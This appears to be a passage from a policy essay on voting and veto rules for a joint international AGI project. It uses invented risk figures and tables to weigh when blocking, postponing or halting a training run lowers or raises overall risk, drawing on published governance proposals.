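Anthropic has made a similar case against pausing alone. Early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company changed its approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research.

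Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen. The second half of the argument is also weaker for a joint project, because a company that falls behind may lose the customers who pay for its safety research, but governments could keep paying for the project's research throughout a block.

### A break-even example

Whether a veto still makes AI safer depends largely on how likely the run is to move elsewhere and how much more dangerous it would be there. The example below uses invented risks to illustrate this.

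Suppose a run carries a 2% risk of disaster inside the project and a 5% risk outside it. Members veto it, and the project gives it up for good. If *p* is the chance that the run then moves outside, the risk with the veto is *p* × 5%. The veto makes a disaster more likely if *p* is above 40%, because the risk is then more than 2%.

To use this rule, members need to agree on how many times riskier the outside run would be than the joint run, but not on how dangerous AI is. With risks of 0.2% for the joint run and 0.5% for the outside run, the break-even point would still be 40%. If the outside run were no riskier than the joint run, this kind of veto could not raise the risk.

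The 40% applies only to outside runs that the veto causes. If an outsider would have done the same run anyway, its 5% risk exists with or without the veto, and blocking the joint run removes the joint run's 2% risk. So if a veto raises the chance of an outside run from 30% to 60%, members should compare the increase of 30 percentage points with the 40%.

#### If the delay makes the later run safer

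Most vetoes would postpone a run and not end it. Members then have to count the risk of the later run too. If that risk is *r*, the break-even chance becomes:

(2% − *r*) / (5% − *r*)

How far *r* falls depends on what researchers learn in the meantime. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger by almost two thirds. By the same assumptions, a year in which the project moves all its research chips to safety work cuts it by almost nine tenths. Applied to the example, these rates give:

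| What happens to the joint run | Its later risk | Risk of the outside run | Veto raises the risk if the chance of moving exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project gives it up | None | 5% | 40% |
| Postponed, and researchers learn nothing | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Postponed a year, usual safety research | 0.7% | 5% | 30% |
| Postponed a year, research chips moved to safety | 0.2% | 5% | 37% |
| Postponed a year, usual safety research, findings halve the outside risk | 0.7% | 2.5% | 72% |

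If researchers learn nothing during the delay, any chance that the training run moves elsewhere makes the veto harmful. Members would have taken that risk only to delay the same run. A project that spent the delay serving customers with its existing models could learn almost nothing.

Sharing safety findings makes the largest difference in the table. But it would mean helping a rival or a former partner, and some findings might also help them build more capable models. For the findings to make AI safer, the outsider would also have to wait long enough to use them.

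These figures assume the project drops its own run if an outsider does the same run first. If the project goes ahead as well, the two risks add up, and the break-even chance in the third row falls from 30% to 26%.

### Testing different vetoes

Members could design the veto so that fewer runs move elsewhere, or so that the runs that do move are less dangerous. The next table uses the same example to compare six designs with having no veto. The chances that a run moves are guesses meant to show how each design works, and other guesses could change the ranking.

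| Design | Chance the run moves | Later risk inside | Risk outside | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | – | 2% (now) | – | 2.0% |
| Plain veto for a year | 50% | 0.7% | 5% | 2.9% |
| The same, also covering members' own runs | 15% | 0.7% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Six months, with research chips moved to safety | 25% | 0.7% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Override possible after three months | 10% | 1.5% | 5% | 1.9% |
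| A year, with compensation for the blocked member | 30% | 0.7% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Run allowed elsewhere under the project's inspectors | 100% | – | 3% | 3.0% |

Extending the veto to members' own runs helps most here, because members are the most likely to repeat a blocked run. The remaining 15% chance comes from non-members and from members that cheat or leave. But a blocked member has more reason to leave if it can't do the work at home either. If departures pushed the chance of the run moving elsewhere above 30%, members would be safer with no veto.

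A six-month limit on a veto gives a member little reason to start a separate effort that would take 15 months. It would do less to deter the United States, which in the earlier examples could repeat a run in three months. A shorter block normally leaves less time to learn about safety, but under Gan's assumptions, researchers learn slightly more in six months with all research chips on safety than in a year at the usual level. In this example, a short veto with a safety program is therefore better than a long one without it.

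A majority that can override the veto after a waiting period, as Intelsat's could after 60 days on some decisions, has even less reason to leave the project. It also has less reason to answer the objection, because it can just wait. Members could require the project to run the tests the objector asked for before any override.

Here, compensation only brings the risk back to 2%, the level without a veto. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) considers a related idea, letting rival countries buy shares in the leading AI company. Bostrom thinks this would not be enough today to make rivals abandon their own programs, though it might make those programs smaller or less urgent. He thinks the shares could persuade rivals to step back if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

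Compensating a blocked member with chips would help it do the run on its own. A share of the project's future profits would instead give it a reason to wait, because it would lose that share if it went ahead alone.

**Inspectors.** Letting the run proceed elsewhere under the project's inspectors has the highest risk in the table, because permission makes the outside run certain and the example assumes that it would still be riskier under inspection than inside the project. The option makes sense when a member will go ahead whatever the others decide, because inspection then lowers the risk from 5% to 3%. It could also make sense if members object to the site rather than the model, for example because they fear that spies could steal the model from a project with staff from many countries. But if members promised inspected runs in advance, any blocked government could ask for one.

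Requiring members to give safety reasons for a veto changes which runs they block. If they could block only runs with an estimated risk of at least 4%, the break-even chance of the work moving elsewhere would be at least 80%, as long as the outside risk stayed at 5%. Such a rule would also make it harder to use the veto to protect a domestic company. But a determined government could probably still find a safety reason, and a detailed public explanation might teach others how to build the dangerous ability.

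Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests a way to separate safety judgments from strategy in a project run by the American government alone. The project's board would judge only technical safety, and a separate team would estimate the risk without deciding whether to proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the separation can't be perfect, because fear of a rival may affect how much risk a board will tolerate. A joint project could still require an estimate from such a team before a veto took effect.

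### Do members vote to start a run or to stop it?

A voting rule also needs a default for when members can't agree. Suppose a decision needs six of nine votes, and five members think a run is too dangerous. If runs need approval to start, the five can block it. If runs start unless members vote to stop them, the five are one vote short and the run goes ahead.

Requiring unanimity widens the difference between a veto over restrictions and a veto over training runs. Aarne and Petrie note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that if every government must agree to a new restriction, the one most willing to take risks largely decides how strict the rules are. When a training run needs unanimous approval instead, the most cautious government decides whether it goes ahead.

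Aarne and Petrie also describe a strict default that governments might accept after a serious AI accident. Chips would block all large computations at first, and governments would add exceptions as they learned which kinds were safe. The rules would stay strict until governments agreed to loosen them.

In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, a supermajority of the board would have to approve each stage of a training run, so a minority could stop it. The board would vote before the main training, before post-training, before staff use the model in their own work, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough, and objectors would not have to prove that the step was dangerous.

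Any technical employee could halt a run immediately, as workers on a Toyota production line can. The longer the pause, the more senior the people who would have to approve it, partly to guard against sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority to resume a run as well. Under a two-thirds rule, four members of a nine-member board could therefore keep a run stopped after one engineer had halted it.

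More work would probably escape these rules in a joint project. Its members would be governments, some with AI industries of their own, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's board would consist of technical experts. The American government might also be able to prevent competing runs at home by controlling the supply of computing power, though its legal authority to do so is disputed, according to the paper. A joint project would have to rely on its members' promises.

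Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced AI before developers can train it, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. In a joint project, a pause could last until researchers found a way to prove safety, which might take years. The longer it lasted, the more likely somebody outside would be to do the run, and the chance could eventually pass the break-even point.

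If members voted to halt a run halfway, they would know more about the model than they did before the run began, but the project would already hold a partly trained version. Unless the project locked the weights when it stopped, the halt would be easier to undo elsewhere than a refusal to start. In the earlier example, a member with a copy and enough chips could finish the training in less than three months.

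Members also need a rule for when a halt runs out. In the MIRI draft, an emergency limit lapses after 30 days unless the council confirms it, so training can resume if the council can't agree. A joint project could require approval to start a run, let any member halt it for 30 days, and require a majority to extend the halt. Thirty days would be too short for most members to gain anything by leaving. To stop one government from calling repeated halts, the project could require new evidence for each one.
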